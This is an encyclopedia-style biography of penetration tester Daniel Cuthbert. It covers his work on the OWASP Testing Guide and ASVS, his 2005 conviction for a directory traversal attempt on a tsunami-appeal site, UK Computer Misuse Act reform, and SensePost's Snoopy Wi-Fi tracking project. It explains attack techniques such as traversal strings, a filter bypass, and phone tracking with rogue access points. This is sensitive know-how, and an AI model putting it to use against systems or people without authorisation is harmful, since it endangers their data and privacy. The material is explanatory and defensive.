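# Daniel Cuthbert: penetration tester and co-author of application security standards

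## Early penetration testing and the first OWASP Testing Guide, to 2004

Daniel Cuthbert is a British-based computer security researcher and the global head of cyber security research at the Santander banking group. He co-wrote the OWASP Testing Guide and the Application Security Verification Standard, two widely used documents on web application security. In 2005 a London court convicted him of a computer crime for testing a charity's donation site without permission. He now helps advise the British government on the security of its systems. He helped write down the methods of security testing when the profession was young, and his case was an early test of the law that limits it.

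### Penetration testing and permission

A penetration tester attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester and owner usually first agree in writing on which machines may be tested, when, and by what methods. The tester then acts much as an intruder would, but without doing real damage, and gives the owner a report of the weaknesses found and how to fix them.

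A hired tester may send the same request as a thief and get the same answer, but the tester has the owner's consent. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 made that consent a matter of criminal law by making unauthorised access to a computer an offence in its first section. According to Wilson's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (2019), the justification for the offence was that conduct which might otherwise pass for digital trespass did a wrong of its own, because it compromised the integrity of a computer, program or system. On that reasoning, a tester with good intentions still needs permission.

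Penetration testers began testing web applications in the late 1990s, as companies moved shops, newspapers and bank accounts on to the web. Until then they had mostly probed networks. They looked for machines that answered from the internet, worked out which operating system and server software each one ran, and checked these against lists of known holes. Thousands of organisations ran the same products, so once somebody had found a hole in one place, a scanning program could look for it everywhere else. A web application is a program that builds a page in reply to what a visitor types, and very often only one company runs it.

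A login page might paste the visitor's name straight into a database command written in the language SQL. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and may get in without a password or read other customers' records. Testers call this SQL injection. A scanner that only recognises operating systems will miss it, because the mistake is in a few lines of code unique to that site.

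### Cuthbert's way in

Cuthbert came to penetration testing from fashion, which he had studied with a creative career in mind. In a podcast interview, Recorded Future's *Protecting the Financial Sector Never Goes out of Style* (2020), he said that he got involved in hacking in the mid-1990s and that there was hardly a penetration testing industry to join. People with his interests became developers, network or system administrators, or other kinds of engineers, as he did. He liked taking things apart to find out how they worked. In 1997 he got a job at the Financial Times, where he says he helped build the first ft.com website.

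He told this story more than twenty years later, in a conversation about creative people in security, which may partly explain the emphasis on fashion. The background itself seems accurate. Simon Edwards, who interviewed him for SE Labs' *Daniel Cuthbert* (2022) and had known him since the early days of the American hacker conference DEF CON, said he had guessed it from Cuthbert's clothes. Edwards also remembered him running OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, on a laptop. Cuthbert told Recorded Future that he was a visual person, bad at writing code and at mathematics, and that his artistic side had become useful in his work only in the previous four or five years.

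He took a master's degree in information security at the University of Westminster, in 2000 according to Champions Speakers, an agency that books him for talks. The agency's dates may be unreliable, since its biography gives both 2010 and 2012 for one of his later promotions. It lists him as a security researcher at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2004, on a team that worked on penetration testing across the bank's global business.

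Cuthbert was probably a contractor at the bank. *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, published by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), describes a penetration and software tester whom the bank had contracted, and iTnews' *Hacker found guilty of probing tsunami website* calls him a freelance consultant. In January 2020 Cuthbert said he had been involved with banks, and testing for them, for 15 years, which fits a start at around the time of this job. He added that banks in those days shared less with one another than they should have.

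### The founding of OWASP

By the time he was testing for ABN AMRO, Cuthbert had spent about two years as a volunteer for OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project (since 2023 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes free security guidance. OWASP grew out of a suggestion, made on a security mailing list in September 2001, for a project to define an industry standard method for testing web applications. Mark Curphey agreed to co-ordinate it. In a message of 24 September, kept on OWASP's archived wiki, he wrote that as he discussed the idea with others he had come to see a need for something much wider, covering the design, development and deployment of web applications and a standard way of classifying attacks. At that point he had a "quick and dirty web site" and a list of vacancies for volunteers.

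In the same message, Curphey sorted tests by how much the owner lets the tester see. The tester has the full source code in a white-box test and only what an ordinary user has in a black-box test. Curphey used "glass box" for a test that combined both kinds of access.

The official launch came two months later. Curphey (2001), in *Announcement : The Open Web Application Security Project*, described a market in which customers could not know what they were buying. A firm that ordered an application security review might get a consultant who pressed "scan now" on a tool for finding holes in operating systems, or a full line-by-line reading of the code. He complained that some people wanted everyone to believe application security was a black art, as others had once done with network security.

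His remedy was a Testing Framework, open to all, that would explain how to run a test, analyse the results, fix the problems and report them. He expected it to use attack trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and branch into the possible ways of reaching it. A companion project would first name the basic components of attacks, since most flaws reported on Bugtraq, a large security mailing list, were variants of a few common ones. He also suggested a web service from which anyone could download sets of attacks for testing tools, if someone, probably the government, would pay for it.

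RUSI's *Daniel Cuthbert*, his profile page at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence and security think tank where he is an associate fellow, calls him a founding member of OWASP. OWASP's *User:DCuthbert*, his page on the archived wiki, says he had been involved since 2002 and joined Curphey in creating the Testing Guide. The early documents support the 2002 date. Curphey's launch message names four members of a technical committee and thanks three other people, and Cuthbert is not among them. *A Guide to Building Secure Web Applications* (2002), OWASP's manual for developers by Curphey, Endler and colleagues, has seventeen authors, and he is not one of them either. The description "founding member" fits better if OWASP's founding is dated to 21 April 2004, when, according to OWASP (2013), it was established as a charity in the United States, because by then he was leading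 one of its main projects.

### A common method for testers

The Testing Guide was meant to replace each tester's own habits with a repeatable method. Two competent testers could test the same application differently and report different findings, and the customer couldn't tell whether the one who found less had missed flaws or there were few to find. Eoin Keary, who later led the project, called for a "consistent, repeatable and defined approach" in a foreword to OWASP's 2013 draft, and complained that the quality and rigour of many vendors' testing was still uneven.

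OWASP's *Testing* describes the method that later editions of the guide settled on. The tester starts with little or no knowledge of the application. In the first, passive phase, the tester uses the site, gathers information and tries to understand its logic. The tester then begins the active phase, testing for specific weaknesses one after another.

One of the first sections that contributors finished was on session tokens. After a login, a site gives the visitor's browser a token, a string of characters that identifies the visitor in every later request. A tester without a written procedure might just glance at a token and decide that it looks random. With one, the tester can collect a large number of tokens, look for a pattern such as a counter or the time of day, and try to predict the next token. If that works, an attacker could take over another customer's session.

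OWASP's first attempt at such a guide stalled. David Endler, a researcher at the security company iDefense, started a draft methodology that had reached version 0.7 by 2003. The present Testing Guide also dates back to 2003, and OWASP names Cuthbert as one of its original editors. In February 2004 Curphey announced that the guide would come in two parts, with Part One covering the why, what, where and when of testing, and Part Two the how. He wrote in *New OWASP Article, Project Update and Summer Conference !* (2004) that he expected the first release within four or five weeks. By late April he had 95 per cent of Part One and was looking for a technical editor to make several authors' drafts read well, according to his message *Technical Editor for OWASP Testing Project Needed* (2004).

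Cuthbert led Part Two of the guide. On 23 May, in *OWASP Testing Guide Part Two call for volunteers* (2004), he asked for people who could test web applications, write up their methods and meet deadlines. Three weeks later, in *what happened to the web testing methodology* (2004), Curphey reported that Cuthbert was heading up "the hands on technical stuff" and had just started. The revision history in OWASP's *Testing Guide Frontispiece* (2014) lists Cuthbert as lead of the whole guide from 2003 to 2005, but the 2004 messages suggest that Curphey steered Part One and Cuthbert the technical half.

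Some readers preferred the old draft. Mads Rasmussen (2004), of the firm Open Communications Security, argued in the same June discussion that Endler's unfinished document had felt more like a methodology, and that people kept asking him for copies. Two days earlier, Curphey had written that Endler's version bore no resemblance to the new guide. Glyn Geoghegan, who wrote the section on session tokens, remembered the old draft as full of yellow highlighting and notes to self, but said that much of its technical content was going into the new one. Curphey's and Geoghegan's statements are compatible if the contributors reused the old material under a new plan.

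Curphey then explained why he had changed the plan. A manual for testing an operating system can include an instruction to check the permissions on a particular file, but applications are "generally bespoke, organic and complex beasts", and no single script will suit them all. Endler's document had been turning into a black-box script, and Curphey thought penetration testing was rarely the most effective way to find flaws in a web application for the money or time spent. Testing the design could be worth more and take less of both. This argument fits awkwardly with the penetration tester's manual that the project later produced, but Curphey did leave room for Rasmussen, saying that the penetration testing material for Part Two could easily become a separate methodology if people wanted one.

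### The checklist and version 1.0

Many financial firms had asked OWASP for a list to use when they ran or commissioned a penetration test, and in April 2004 the project released one ahead of the guide. Williams (2004), in *New PenTest Checklist from OWASP*, explained that the list gave the issues a tester should cover and left the choice of technique open. The revision history dates version 1.1 to 14 July 2004, and Cuthbert announced it a week later.

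Cuthbert's message, *OWASP Penetration Test Checklist v1.1* (2004), described a list of issues that any standard web application test should cover and gave three uses for it. A company could include it in a request for proposals so that all the testing firms bid on the same work. It could also serve as a benchmark for comparing the work of different teams, in-house or external. Testers could follow it as a checklist. Volunteers had already produced Korean and Spanish versions.

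A list of this kind sets a minimum standard. A bank can use it to see that a tester has skipped something, but not to judge how well the tester did the rest. OWASP's 2013 draft advised readers against using the guide as a checklist at all, because new weaknesses keep appearing. It is uncertain how much of the list's wording is Cuthbert's. Jeff Williams of Aspect Security announced the first version and Cuthbert the second, and neither message names an author.

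Guide 1.0 followed in December 2004, well after the date Curphey had first given for Part One. The Black Hat security conference's speaker biography, *Daniel Cuthbert*, gives the guide's release year as 2003, the year the work began.

### After the handover

Cuthbert handed the guide to Keary in 2005, who moved it to OWASP's wiki, where anyone could edit it. Matteo Meucci took charge of the second version in October 2006 and has been a lead of the project since 2007. According to OWASP's progress notes (2006), one of his early changes was to rename the chapter on "manual testing" techniques to "Web Application Penetration Testing", which brought the guide closer to what Rasmussen had asked for. In *New release*, Meucci (2007) called version 2 a complete rewrite that incorporated the earlier guide and the 2004 checklist. It ran to 272 pages and 46 controls, the individual things to test, and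 had 39 authors and 20 reviewers. Cuthbert was both an author and a reviewer. He is not listed as either for version 3 (64 test cases) or version 4 in 2014 (87 test cases). The 2013 draft includes a test for directory traversal, in which the tester puts "../" into a web address to see whether the server gives access to folders outside the public site.

After a rewrite and three changes of edition, little of the 2004 wording can be left. The current edition still has the two-part design, with a framework for testing at every stage of an application's life, from before development begins to maintenance, and instructions for individual tests. As of 2026, the guide is called the Web Security Testing Guide. Version 4.2 is OWASP's current release, and volunteers are working on version 5.0. Each test has its own identifier, such as WSTG-INFO-02, so that testers can cite the exact procedure they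 followed in their reports.

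## The tsunami-appeal prosecution and the law on unauthorised testing

In December 2004 OWASP released its Testing Guide, whose technical half Cuthbert had led. On 31 December he was at work for ABN AMRO, running several tests at once in different browser windows on his Apple PowerBook. He was also reading news about the tsunami that had struck the coasts of the Indian Ocean five days earlier. He gave £30 through a donation website for the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money jointly for British aid charities. British Telecom (BT) ran the part of the site that collected the payments.

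The fullest account of what followed is by Peter Sommer, a digital evidence specialist at the London School of Economics, in the article that SCL published. Sommer was the defence's expert witness, so he was not neutral, but he had examined the logs and included several facts unfavourable to Cuthbert. SCL's website dates the article to November 1999, which must be wrong. Open Rights Group's *Computer Misuse Act reform* dates it to 16 January 2006, which fits because Sommer describes a bill as due in March 2006.

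### New Year's Eve 2004

Cuthbert had just given his name, address and card details to a site that he now suspected was a fake. Sommer writes that the site had been slow and that Cuthbert thought its graphics poor. Newspapers were also reporting heavily on phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted organisation's website to collect passwords and card numbers. *Tsunami hacker convicted* (Oates, 2005) adds, from Cuthbert's evidence in court, that no thank-you or confirmation page had appeared after he paid.

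He then typed "../../../" into the browser's address line. This is a directory traversal test, an attempt to reach folders outside the public site. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above this one". If a server keeps its public pages in /var/www/appeal, three steps up lead to the top of the disk, from which a visitor can name any other file, such as a Unix system's list of user accounts. A badly protected server would send that file back like a web page. On a machine that takes donations, other files might contain the database password or donors' details. A properly configured server checks where the path leads and refuses the request.

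According to The Register's *Security pros savage Tsunami hacker verdict*, the string Cuthbert typed would have moved him up three directories on an unprotected site. The string as reported named no file, so even a poorly secured server would probably have shown him a folder listing at most. BT's server rejected the request. A BT witness later confirmed that the request would not have affected the server, which ran the Unix system Solaris, even if nobody had noticed it. Sommer writes that Cuthbert felt relieved and thought no more about it.

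But BT had noticed. Its intrusion detection system compared incoming traffic with the patterns of known attacks, and a row of "../" is among the easiest to recognise. The alarm went off at BT's offices in Edinburgh, and the company called the police. They found him easily because he had given the site his name and address minutes before the alarm, and both the site's ordinary logs and the detection system had recorded his IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The IP address led to ABN AMRO.

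Sommer describes one test, while Oates and The Register report two, which The Register places between 15.12 and 15.15. Sommer may have counted two similar requests as a single test. The difference does not affect the verdict, since one request was enough for the offence.

### The police interview and the trial

In an interview with the Metropolitan Police's Computer Crime Unit, Cuthbert said that the bank's testing environment included a proxy server, a machine that passes on web requests for other machines, and that this server had caused the activity. This was untrue, and he later said he had panicked. He gave a more accurate account when the detective pressed him. The detective had a master's degree from the University of Westminster, where Cuthbert had also studied. Cuthbert lectured there and at Royal Holloway, and had taught some members of the unit, according to The Register.

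Sommer thought this first story partly influenced the Crown Prosecution Service's decision to prosecute, and that fear of a fall in donations might have been another reason. Detective Inspector Chris Simpson, who headed the unit, made that argument after the verdict, saying in iTnews' *The Cuthbert conviction* that any loss of public confidence, for instance if someone revealed a vulnerability, would have seriously undermined the appeal. Cuthbert had found no vulnerability and revealed nothing.

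The case came before District Judge Quentin Purdy at Horseferry Road Magistrates' Court in London in October 2005. Cuthbert pleaded not guilty. The two sides hardly differed on what had happened, because logs from the donation site and ABN AMRO recorded in detail his visits to news sites, the donation and then the attempted traversal. They showed no other attack, no fraud and no effort to hide. His laptop added little. Its browser kept visited pages for only seven days, so the examiners found deleted fragments, but they could see which programs he had installed. The defence argued that a man with these tools and his skills could have caused large-scale disruption without being detected, and that he plainly had not tried.

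The Crown accepted that Cuthbert had no malicious motive but argued that he must have known the traversal was unauthorised, and Purdy agreed. On 6 October Purdy found the case proved "with some considerable regret", fined Cuthbert £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. He told Cuthbert that the conviction would have considerably more serious consequences than any sentence the court could impose, but that he had "crossed an inappropriate line" and caused others anxiety, expense and lost time. Purdy also remarked that Cuthbert had not been candid with the police.

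ABN AMRO had dropped him after the arrest, and he had only recently found other work. Reports of the hearing differ on compensation. Oates wrote that the prosecution asked for nothing beyond costs and declined to seize the laptop. Barker (2005) reported in *Tsunami 'hacker' is innocent, say readers* that the judge rejected a claim for damages on the grounds that Cuthbert had suffered enough.

### Sections 1 and 17 of the Act

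To convict Cuthbert under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act as it then stood, the prosecution had to prove that he had caused a computer to perform a function, intending to gain access to a program or data held in any computer. It also had to prove that the access he intended was unauthorised and that he knew this when he caused the computer to perform the function.

Under section 17, a person's access is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control access of that kind and do not have consent from someone who is. MacEwan (2008), in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, calls authority the keystone of the Act and criticises the courts for having been inconsistent about it. The definition is harder to apply to public websites because their owners consent to many requests from strangers without listing which ones. Cuthbert had consent from BT and the DEC to view the pages and donate.

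That consent didn't cover everything he might send to the server. MacEwan quotes an analogy by the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, who was writing about two police officers' private use of the police computer. If a host lets a guest into the study to read the books, and the guest goes in to drink the sherry, the guest has no authority to drink it and, in Smith's view, none to enter the room either. The court in Cuthbert's case reasoned similarly that the site's operators had not consented to directory traversal under any circumstances.

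BT's server refused Cuthbert's request, but that did not help him because section 1 does not require the access to succeed. A server that checks and rejects a request has performed a function, and so has the laptop that sent it. The offence is complete at that point if the sender meant to get in and knew that he had no permission. Purdy found that Cuthbert had "intended to secure access, in an unauthorised way".

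His motive did not help either. The intent required by section 1 is an intent to gain access, whatever the access is for. The judge said, "Unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence". MacEwan points out that this follows from the Act's purpose of protecting the integrity of computers, even against trespass that would normally be only a civil wrong on land.

Cuthbert's barrister, Mr Harding, argued that the case came close to strict liability, where guilt does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, and asked for some form of discharge. The comparison is a little too strong, since the prosecution had to prove both intent and knowledge. According to Open Rights Group, the knowledge requirement has generally protected people who stray into closed parts of a system. But it was of little use to a professional tester, who could not plausibly claim that he did not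 know what "../../../" was for.

### An "attempt", and a precedent?

iTnews called this the first conviction for attempted, rather than actual, unauthorised access. In everyday language that is a fair description of what he did, but legally it is wrong. The court convicted him of the full offence, because section 1 already covers a person who tries and fails. A conviction for an attempt was not even available. The general law on attempts, in the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, applies only to offences that can go to the Crown Court, and until October 2008 only magistrates could try a section 1 offence.

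A magistrates' court cannot set a legal precedent because its rulings do not bind other courts, although the same article predicted that Cuthbert's case would set a precedent. Another district judge could have interpreted the same section differently. For a binding interpretation, one side has to take a case to the High Court or a higher court, and Cuthbert's apparently never reached either.

Such a ruling may settle little, as a case from the following month shows. A youth had used a program called Avalanche to send more than five million emails to an insurance company that had dismissed him. He was charged with unauthorised modification under section 3 of the Act. The district judge at Wimbledon accepted that each message was authorised, because a mail server exists to receive email, and the youth went free. Sommer, the defence expert in both cases, thought the two judges had kept to the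 wording of the Act and left it to Parliament to extend the law. In 2006 the High Court held that the Wimbledon judge had been wrong to find no case to answer and sent the case back. The defendant then pleaded guilty.

Cuthbert's conviction mattered more as a warning to other testers. MacEwan reports that from 1990 to 2006 prosecutors in England and Wales brought only 214 defendants before magistrates with an offence under the Act as the main charge, and that 161 of them were convicted. With so few cases, testers were bound to study one against a member of their own profession. Sommer expected them to insist from then on that clients state exactly what testing they authorised.

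### Reactions in 2005

Sommer had "grave misgivings" about the decision to prosecute. He told Oates that the judge understood the issues well but had taken a very strict view of the wording, and that the police should deal with minor offences by "talking, warning and slapping wrists". He also expected security professionals to be warier of helping the police. Cuthbert, who was upset and thinking of leaving the industry, said the court had "set the bar so high" that there ought to be thousands of convictions for similar acts. The police disagreed, and Detective Constable Robert Burls hoped the verdict would reassure the public that the donation site had been secure.

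More than 1,000 readers of the technology site ZDNet UK answered an online poll, and 92 per cent of them thought the court should not have convicted Cuthbert. The voters were self-selected, not a representative sample of the public, and opinion was more divided in the site's comments than in the poll.

Neil Barrett, a computer crime expert, defended the verdict because Cuthbert had tried to go beyond an ordinary user's level of access. Barrett said that professionals do this too, but with permission. The rule came from Cuthbert's own profession, and it is hard to see how he could have been unaware of it.

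It is also doubtful that the test could have told Cuthbert whether the site was genuine. One security consultant asked Barker's readers whether breaking in, or failing to, would show that a site is genuine. A criminal's server may be well protected, and a charity's may be poorly protected. Sommer reported that other testers knew better checks. The netstat command shows the IP address to which a computer is connected, and a whois search then shows who has registered the site. A visitor can also inspect the site's certificate, the digital document a browser uses to verify a secure site. None of these checks involves asking the server for anything its owner has not offered.

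Both criticisms seem sound, and so does Sommer's. Cuthbert broke a rule of his profession and used the wrong tool, and the verdict is hard to fault on the wording of section 1. But he did no damage and stopped within minutes, and prosecutors have discretion for cases of this kind. He probably lost much of the benefit of that discretion by lying to the police.

### Reform of the Act, 2006 to 2026

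Parliament first made the law stricter, with changes that took effect in October 2008. These allowed the Crown Court to try section 1 offences, raised the maximum sentence there to two years, and created an offence of making, supplying or obtaining tools for computer misuse. MacEwan warned that security researchers and penetration testers develop and share such tools as part of their work, and that a supplier could be guilty merely for believing that someone was likely to misuse one.

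The campaign to add a statutory defence to the Act grew stronger from 2020. In March 2023 a government review by Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, recommended a public interest defence for security researchers. In January 2025 Vallance, by then science minister, rejected amendments in the House of Lords that would have created such a defence, because they might open a loophole for criminals.

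The government changed its position that December. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told a Financial Times conference that "we shouldn't be shutting these people out", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges to rewrite Computer Misuse Act* (2025). He said ministers were looking at a defence that would let researchers "spot and share vulnerabilities" if they met safeguards. In a committee debate on 24 February 2026, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the junior minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of a "limited defence" to section 1. He wanted it to apply across the economy, not only to essential services. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 then put reform of the Act in a National Security Bill.

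Within days, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed by officials, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real, although system owners usually want proof before they act. They would also have to do the testing themselves, leaving it unclear whether work by an AI agent would count. And they would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Only about 300 people have this accreditation, about 0.4 per cent of the sector's workforce.

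Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said a defence tied to certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Ministers reportedly fear that a broad defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. That concern is reasonable, because any intruder the police catch can claim to have been doing research. The accreditation rule is a crude answer to it, because it bases the defence on the tester's credentials instead of their actions.

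The Record also described a researcher who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and later mentioned this to a senior police officer. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Cuthbert's case gives reason to doubt such assurances, since the Crown prosecuted him even though it accepted that he meant no harm.

The bill still appears to be unpublished in December 2026. In July, when the House of Lords debated a different cyber security bill, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* described it as forthcoming. Parliament passed a law with a similar name that month, but UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026) deals with organisations that act for foreign powers. The official text of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, current to 10 September 2026, contains no researchers' defence.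 Such a defence may take another year or more. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a senior National Crime Agency officer told reporters in July that new court orders against cybercrime suspects, part of the same reform, were due in late 2027 or early 2028.

On the terms reported in May, the defence would probably not have covered Cuthbert. Some of the conditions fit his case, since he tested an internet-facing system himself and went no further. A court might accept a single "../../../" as scanning, because automated scanners send such strings all the time, but it might equally treat it as an attempt to break in. The accreditation would have been an obstacle, because the council that awards it did not exist in 2004.

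Cuthbert's purpose might also have excluded him from a legal defence for security researchers. Jarvis described people who look for vulnerabilities to share them, and a clause that the opposition proposed in February similarly required research "aimed at enhancing the resilience" of the system. Cuthbert wanted to know whether he had given his card number to a thief, and he reported nothing to BT or the DEC after the server refused his request.

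## Return to security: SensePost and the Application Security Verification Standard

Cuthbert's conviction did not end his career in security, although the press later reported that it had. In January 2009, The Register's *DEC 'hacker' questions McKinnon political bandwagon* said he had been forced to change career and could no longer work as a security consultant. After some time in Thailand, he was back in Britain, studying for a master's degree in documentary and photojournalism at the London College of Communication. Champions Speakers, the agency that books his talks, mentions no such break and says he joined the security consultancy Corsaire as a principal consultant in 2005 and the testing firm SensePost in 2010.

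Sources from the years in between support the agency's account. Seven months after the verdict, Leyden (2006) called him a London-based security consultant in *Hackers slam McKinnon extradition ruling*. In September 2008, four months before The Register's article, OWASP described him as a principal consultant at Corsaire in a speaker biography for its New York conference. His talk was about assessing financial applications, according to a list of the conference videos on Alibaba Cloud's developer site. A start at Corsaire in 2005 also fits the reports of his trial, since he had just found new work by then.

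Cuthbert's break from security probably began around the end of 2008, three years after the conviction, and lasted a year or two at most. Photography may have been as much a reason for it as the court case. The 2008 biography already called him a published fashion and documentary photographer. His later profile on OWASP's archived wiki listed two master's degrees but named only the one in information security. The other is probably from the photojournalism course.

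### The McKinnon case

The Register's article was about Gary McKinnon, a Briton whom the United States wanted to extradite for breaking into its military computers. McKinnon admitted entering them and said he had been looking for evidence of UFOs. Eighty MPs had signed a motion on his behalf, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, had just attacked the extradition in the Daily Telegraph. Cuthbert said it would be lovely if Johnson talked about Cuthbert's conviction too, but that the chance was slim.

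Cuthbert did not ask for leniency for McKinnon. "Gary committed a crime, end of story," he said. He thought the search for UFOs did not make the break-ins right, and that Johnson was wrong to want special consideration for McKinnon's motives. But he argued that McKinnon should be tried in a British court because the extradition treaty between the two countries was "hardly fair and equal". In 2006 he had also told Leyden that the punishment McKinnon faced did not match the crime.

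The judge in Cuthbert's case had taken the same view of motive. Cuthbert could agree with that view and still think his conviction unjust, since his complaint in 2005 was that the court had treated something thousands of people did as a crime. Ira Winkler, a former US National Security Agency officer, wrote in a reply to Johnson that The Register quoted that McKinnon had caused significant damage, while Cuthbert had essentially typed "cd ..", the command for moving up one folder.

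### SensePost

Charl van der Walt and Roelof Temmingh founded SensePost in South Africa on 14 February 2000. According to SensePost's tenth-birthday letter (2010), they were 24, had about $6,000 between them and used Temmingh's bedroom as their first office. The firm did penetration testing and grew quickly. ITWeb's *SecureData buys 100% of SensePost in cash deal* (2007) put its annual turnover at more than 15 million rand when a larger security group bought it. SensePost also taught hacking courses for professionals, including at the Black Hat conferences, and the birthday letter called teaching the heart of its business model.

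Cuthbert began at SensePost as assessment manager, based in South Africa. SensePost's *About:us* dates his promotion to chief operating officer to 1 October 2012, the same day Dominic White became chief technology officer and Shane Kemp became global sales manager. A company review of 2013, evidently by Cuthbert because its author names White and Kemp as fellow leaders, reported that the company had opened its first London office, in Hackney, and outgrown it within a few months.

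His best-documented research from these years is Snoopy, a system for tracking people through the Wi-Fi on their phones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Snoopy a non NSA flying stingray* reports that he and Glenn Wilkinson first presented it at the 44Con conference in London in 2012. SensePost's *Snoopy* (2012), evidently written by Wilkinson, says that "Daniel and I" had been working on it for the past few months.

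Snoopy relied on probe requests, short messages that a phone with its Wi-Fi switched on kept broadcasting to check for nearby networks it had joined before. Each message contained the phone's hardware address and could contain the name of a network. Snoopy's "drones", small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, recorded these messages and sent them to a central server with the time, the location and the signal strength. If two drones recorded the same hardware address, the same phone had been in both places, and probably its owner too. A public database of Wi-Fi locations could show where a network with an unusual name was, and Google's street photographs would then show the building where the phone's owner lived or worked.

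A drone could also imitate a network the phone was searching for. Once the phone connected, all its traffic passed through the server, where an operator could read or alter it.

Four people sat in London Underground stations with drones for two hours, and Wilkinson spent another 13 hours at King's Cross. Including data from Black Hat in Las Vegas, they recorded 77,498 devices. Wilkinson argued that collecting the broadcasts broke no British law, but suspected that monitoring or changing people's traffic might. It is unclear how much of the software was Cuthbert's. Wilkinson thanked several other colleagues for parts of it and was preparing the code for release himself. SensePost later completely rewrote the software and announced the new version in *Release the hounds! Snoopy 2.0*.

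The team explored its data in Maltego, a link analysis program made by Temmingh's later company, Paterva. It shows people, devices or accounts as points and the connections between them as lines. At 44Con the researchers took the names of all the networks that phones were searching for and removed those that only one phone, or more than twenty, had searched for. The remaining names were likely to belong to small groups, such as colleagues from one office, and one was the conference crew's own network.

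Cuthbert told Recorded Future that he had worked with Maltego at SensePost while "tracking ISIS", and that it suited him because the data was no longer just code. One of the Maltego projects listed in SensePost's notices was an analysis of how ISIS used social media. The notices do not name the analyst, but they make Cuthbert's account credible.

### What the ASVS is

While at SensePost, Cuthbert also became a leader of OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for web applications. Each requirement begins "Verify that" and states a condition the application must meet. The condition has to be specific enough for two reviewers to agree on whether an application complies, so the current version requires passwords to have at least eight characters instead of just saying they should be secure.

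OWASP numbers each requirement by its chapter, section and place in the section. Requirement 1.2.5, for example, is the fifth in the section on preventing injection, in the chapter on encoding and sanitization. It concerns attacks that hide a command for the server's operating system in ordinary input. The numbers change from one version to the next, so a contract that cites only "1.2.5" could later be read as referring to a different requirement. OWASP therefore advises people to cite the version as well, as in v5.0.0-1.2.5.

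OWASP's standard divides its requirements into three levels, each including the ones below it. Level 1 is the minimum, Level 2 is the target for most applications, and Level 3 is for those that need the strongest protection. In the chapter on files, *V5*, for example, Level 1 requires an application to accept only files small enough for it to process without slowing down or failing. At Level 2, it must also check how large a compressed file will become, and how many files it contains, before unpacking it. Level 3 adds a storage quota for each user, so that no single user can fill the disk.

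The Testing Guide, which Cuthbert had helped start a decade earlier, explains how to look for a weakness. The ASVS describes what developers should achieve, so they can use it before there is anything to test. OWASP also intends it as a measure of how far to trust an application and as wording for contracts. The 2004 penetration testing checklist had similar aims, but buyers could use it to specify only what testers should examine, while the ASVS lets them specify what the application itself must do.

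OWASP's best-known publication, the Top 10, has a narrower purpose than the ASVS. It lists the most critical security risks in web applications to raise awareness of them. A team that has dealt with all ten may still have missed many of the roughly 350 requirements in the ASVS.

### A worked example: directory traversal

Requirement 5.3.2 in version 5.0.0 deals with directory traversal, which the standard calls path traversal. Whenever an application builds the path to a file, it should use names that it has generated itself or that come from another trusted source. If it has to use a file name supplied by a visitor, it must validate and clean that name strictly. The requirement is at Level 1, so it applies to every application that claims to meet the standard.

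*Path Traversal*, by 0xn3va, describes an application that would fail. A page displays a picture by taking a file name from the web address, such as 218.png, and adding it to the end of the folder path /var/www/images/. If an attacker replaces the name with "../../../etc/passwd", the server returns the system's list of user accounts.

To verify the requirement, a tester would first search the source code for every place where the application opens, saves or deletes a file, and trace where each file name comes from. If the application stores uploads under random names and keeps visitors' file names only as labels in a database, it passes. If a visitor's file name reaches the file system, the tester examines the checks on it. A filter that only deletes "../" is too weak, because removing "../" from the middle of "....//" leaves "../". A better check works out the full path first, then refuses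 anything outside the permitted folder. Finally, with the owner's permission, the tester sends traversal strings to a running copy to confirm that the application behaves as the code suggests.

A tester who can only send requests might find a vulnerability but cannot show that there are none, because there may be, for example, an unsafe upload form that the tester never found. Cuthbert's testing of the tsunami appeal's site had the same limitation.

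The requirement has changed considerably. Psono's *V16 Files and resources*, a copy of an older edition, dates it to version 2.0 and words it as a ban on using untrusted file data directly in file commands. Version 4.0.3, as reproduced in Cornucopia's *File Execution*, spread the subject over three requirements, one of which told developers to use a "URL API" to prevent traversal. The current text covers the subject in one requirement and is clearer about what a developer should do. Version 2.0 was the first edition that Cuthbert helped lead, but there is no evidence that he wrote this requirement.

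### Versions and leaders

OWASP launched the ASVS in 2008. Mike Boberski led the 2009 edition and wrote it with Jeff Williams and Dave Wichers. Cuthbert is not listed as an author or reviewer of that edition, so he co-authored the later standard but did not originate it.

Cuthbert became joint leader of the standard with Sahba Kazerooni for version 2.0, released in August 2014. The two were also lead authors, with Andrew van der Stock and Krishna Raja. Cuthbert and van der Stock led the project for version 3.0, released in October 2015, and Jim Manico was lead author. Version 4.0 followed in March 2019, and OWASP revised it in 2020 and 2021.

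Version 5.0.0 took much longer. OWASP announced the plan for it in May 2022, and in April 2025 Manico (2025), in *ASVS 5.0 Update*, was still asking members to review its 17 chapters. The team released it on stage at a conference in Barcelona on 30 May 2025. OWASP named Cuthbert, Manico, Josh Grossman and Elar Lang as leaders, with eight other people in a working group. In 2026, OWASP listed only Cuthbert, Lang and Grossman as leaders and counted 141 contributors.

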